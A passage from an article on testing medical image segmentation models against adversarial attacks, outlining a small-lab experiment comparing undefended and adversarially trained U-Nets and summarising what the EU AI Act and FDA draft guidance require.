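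A smaller laboratory could start with 2D images, such as skin lesions or retinal photographs. It could compare an undefended and an adversarially trained U-Net on 30 patients, with two targets (an erased lesion and a shifted margin), two losses, three starting points and 300 steps per run. That is 216,000 steps, or three hours at 20 steps per second. Even one successful attack on the defended model would be informative. If none succeeded, and the undefended model failed as expected, the upper bound on the success rate against the defended model would be about 10%.

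Re-testing a published model would also save the training time, but only if its developers have released the code and weights. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that the researchers who examined the 2018 classifier defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs. The attacks that developers must address, where appropriate, include adversarial examples. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software lists model evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to cause an incorrect output, among the cybersecurity threats manufacturers should consider. Neither document prescribes a particular attack, perturbation budget or pass mark for segmentation, so a manufacturer would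 still have to justify its choice of test.
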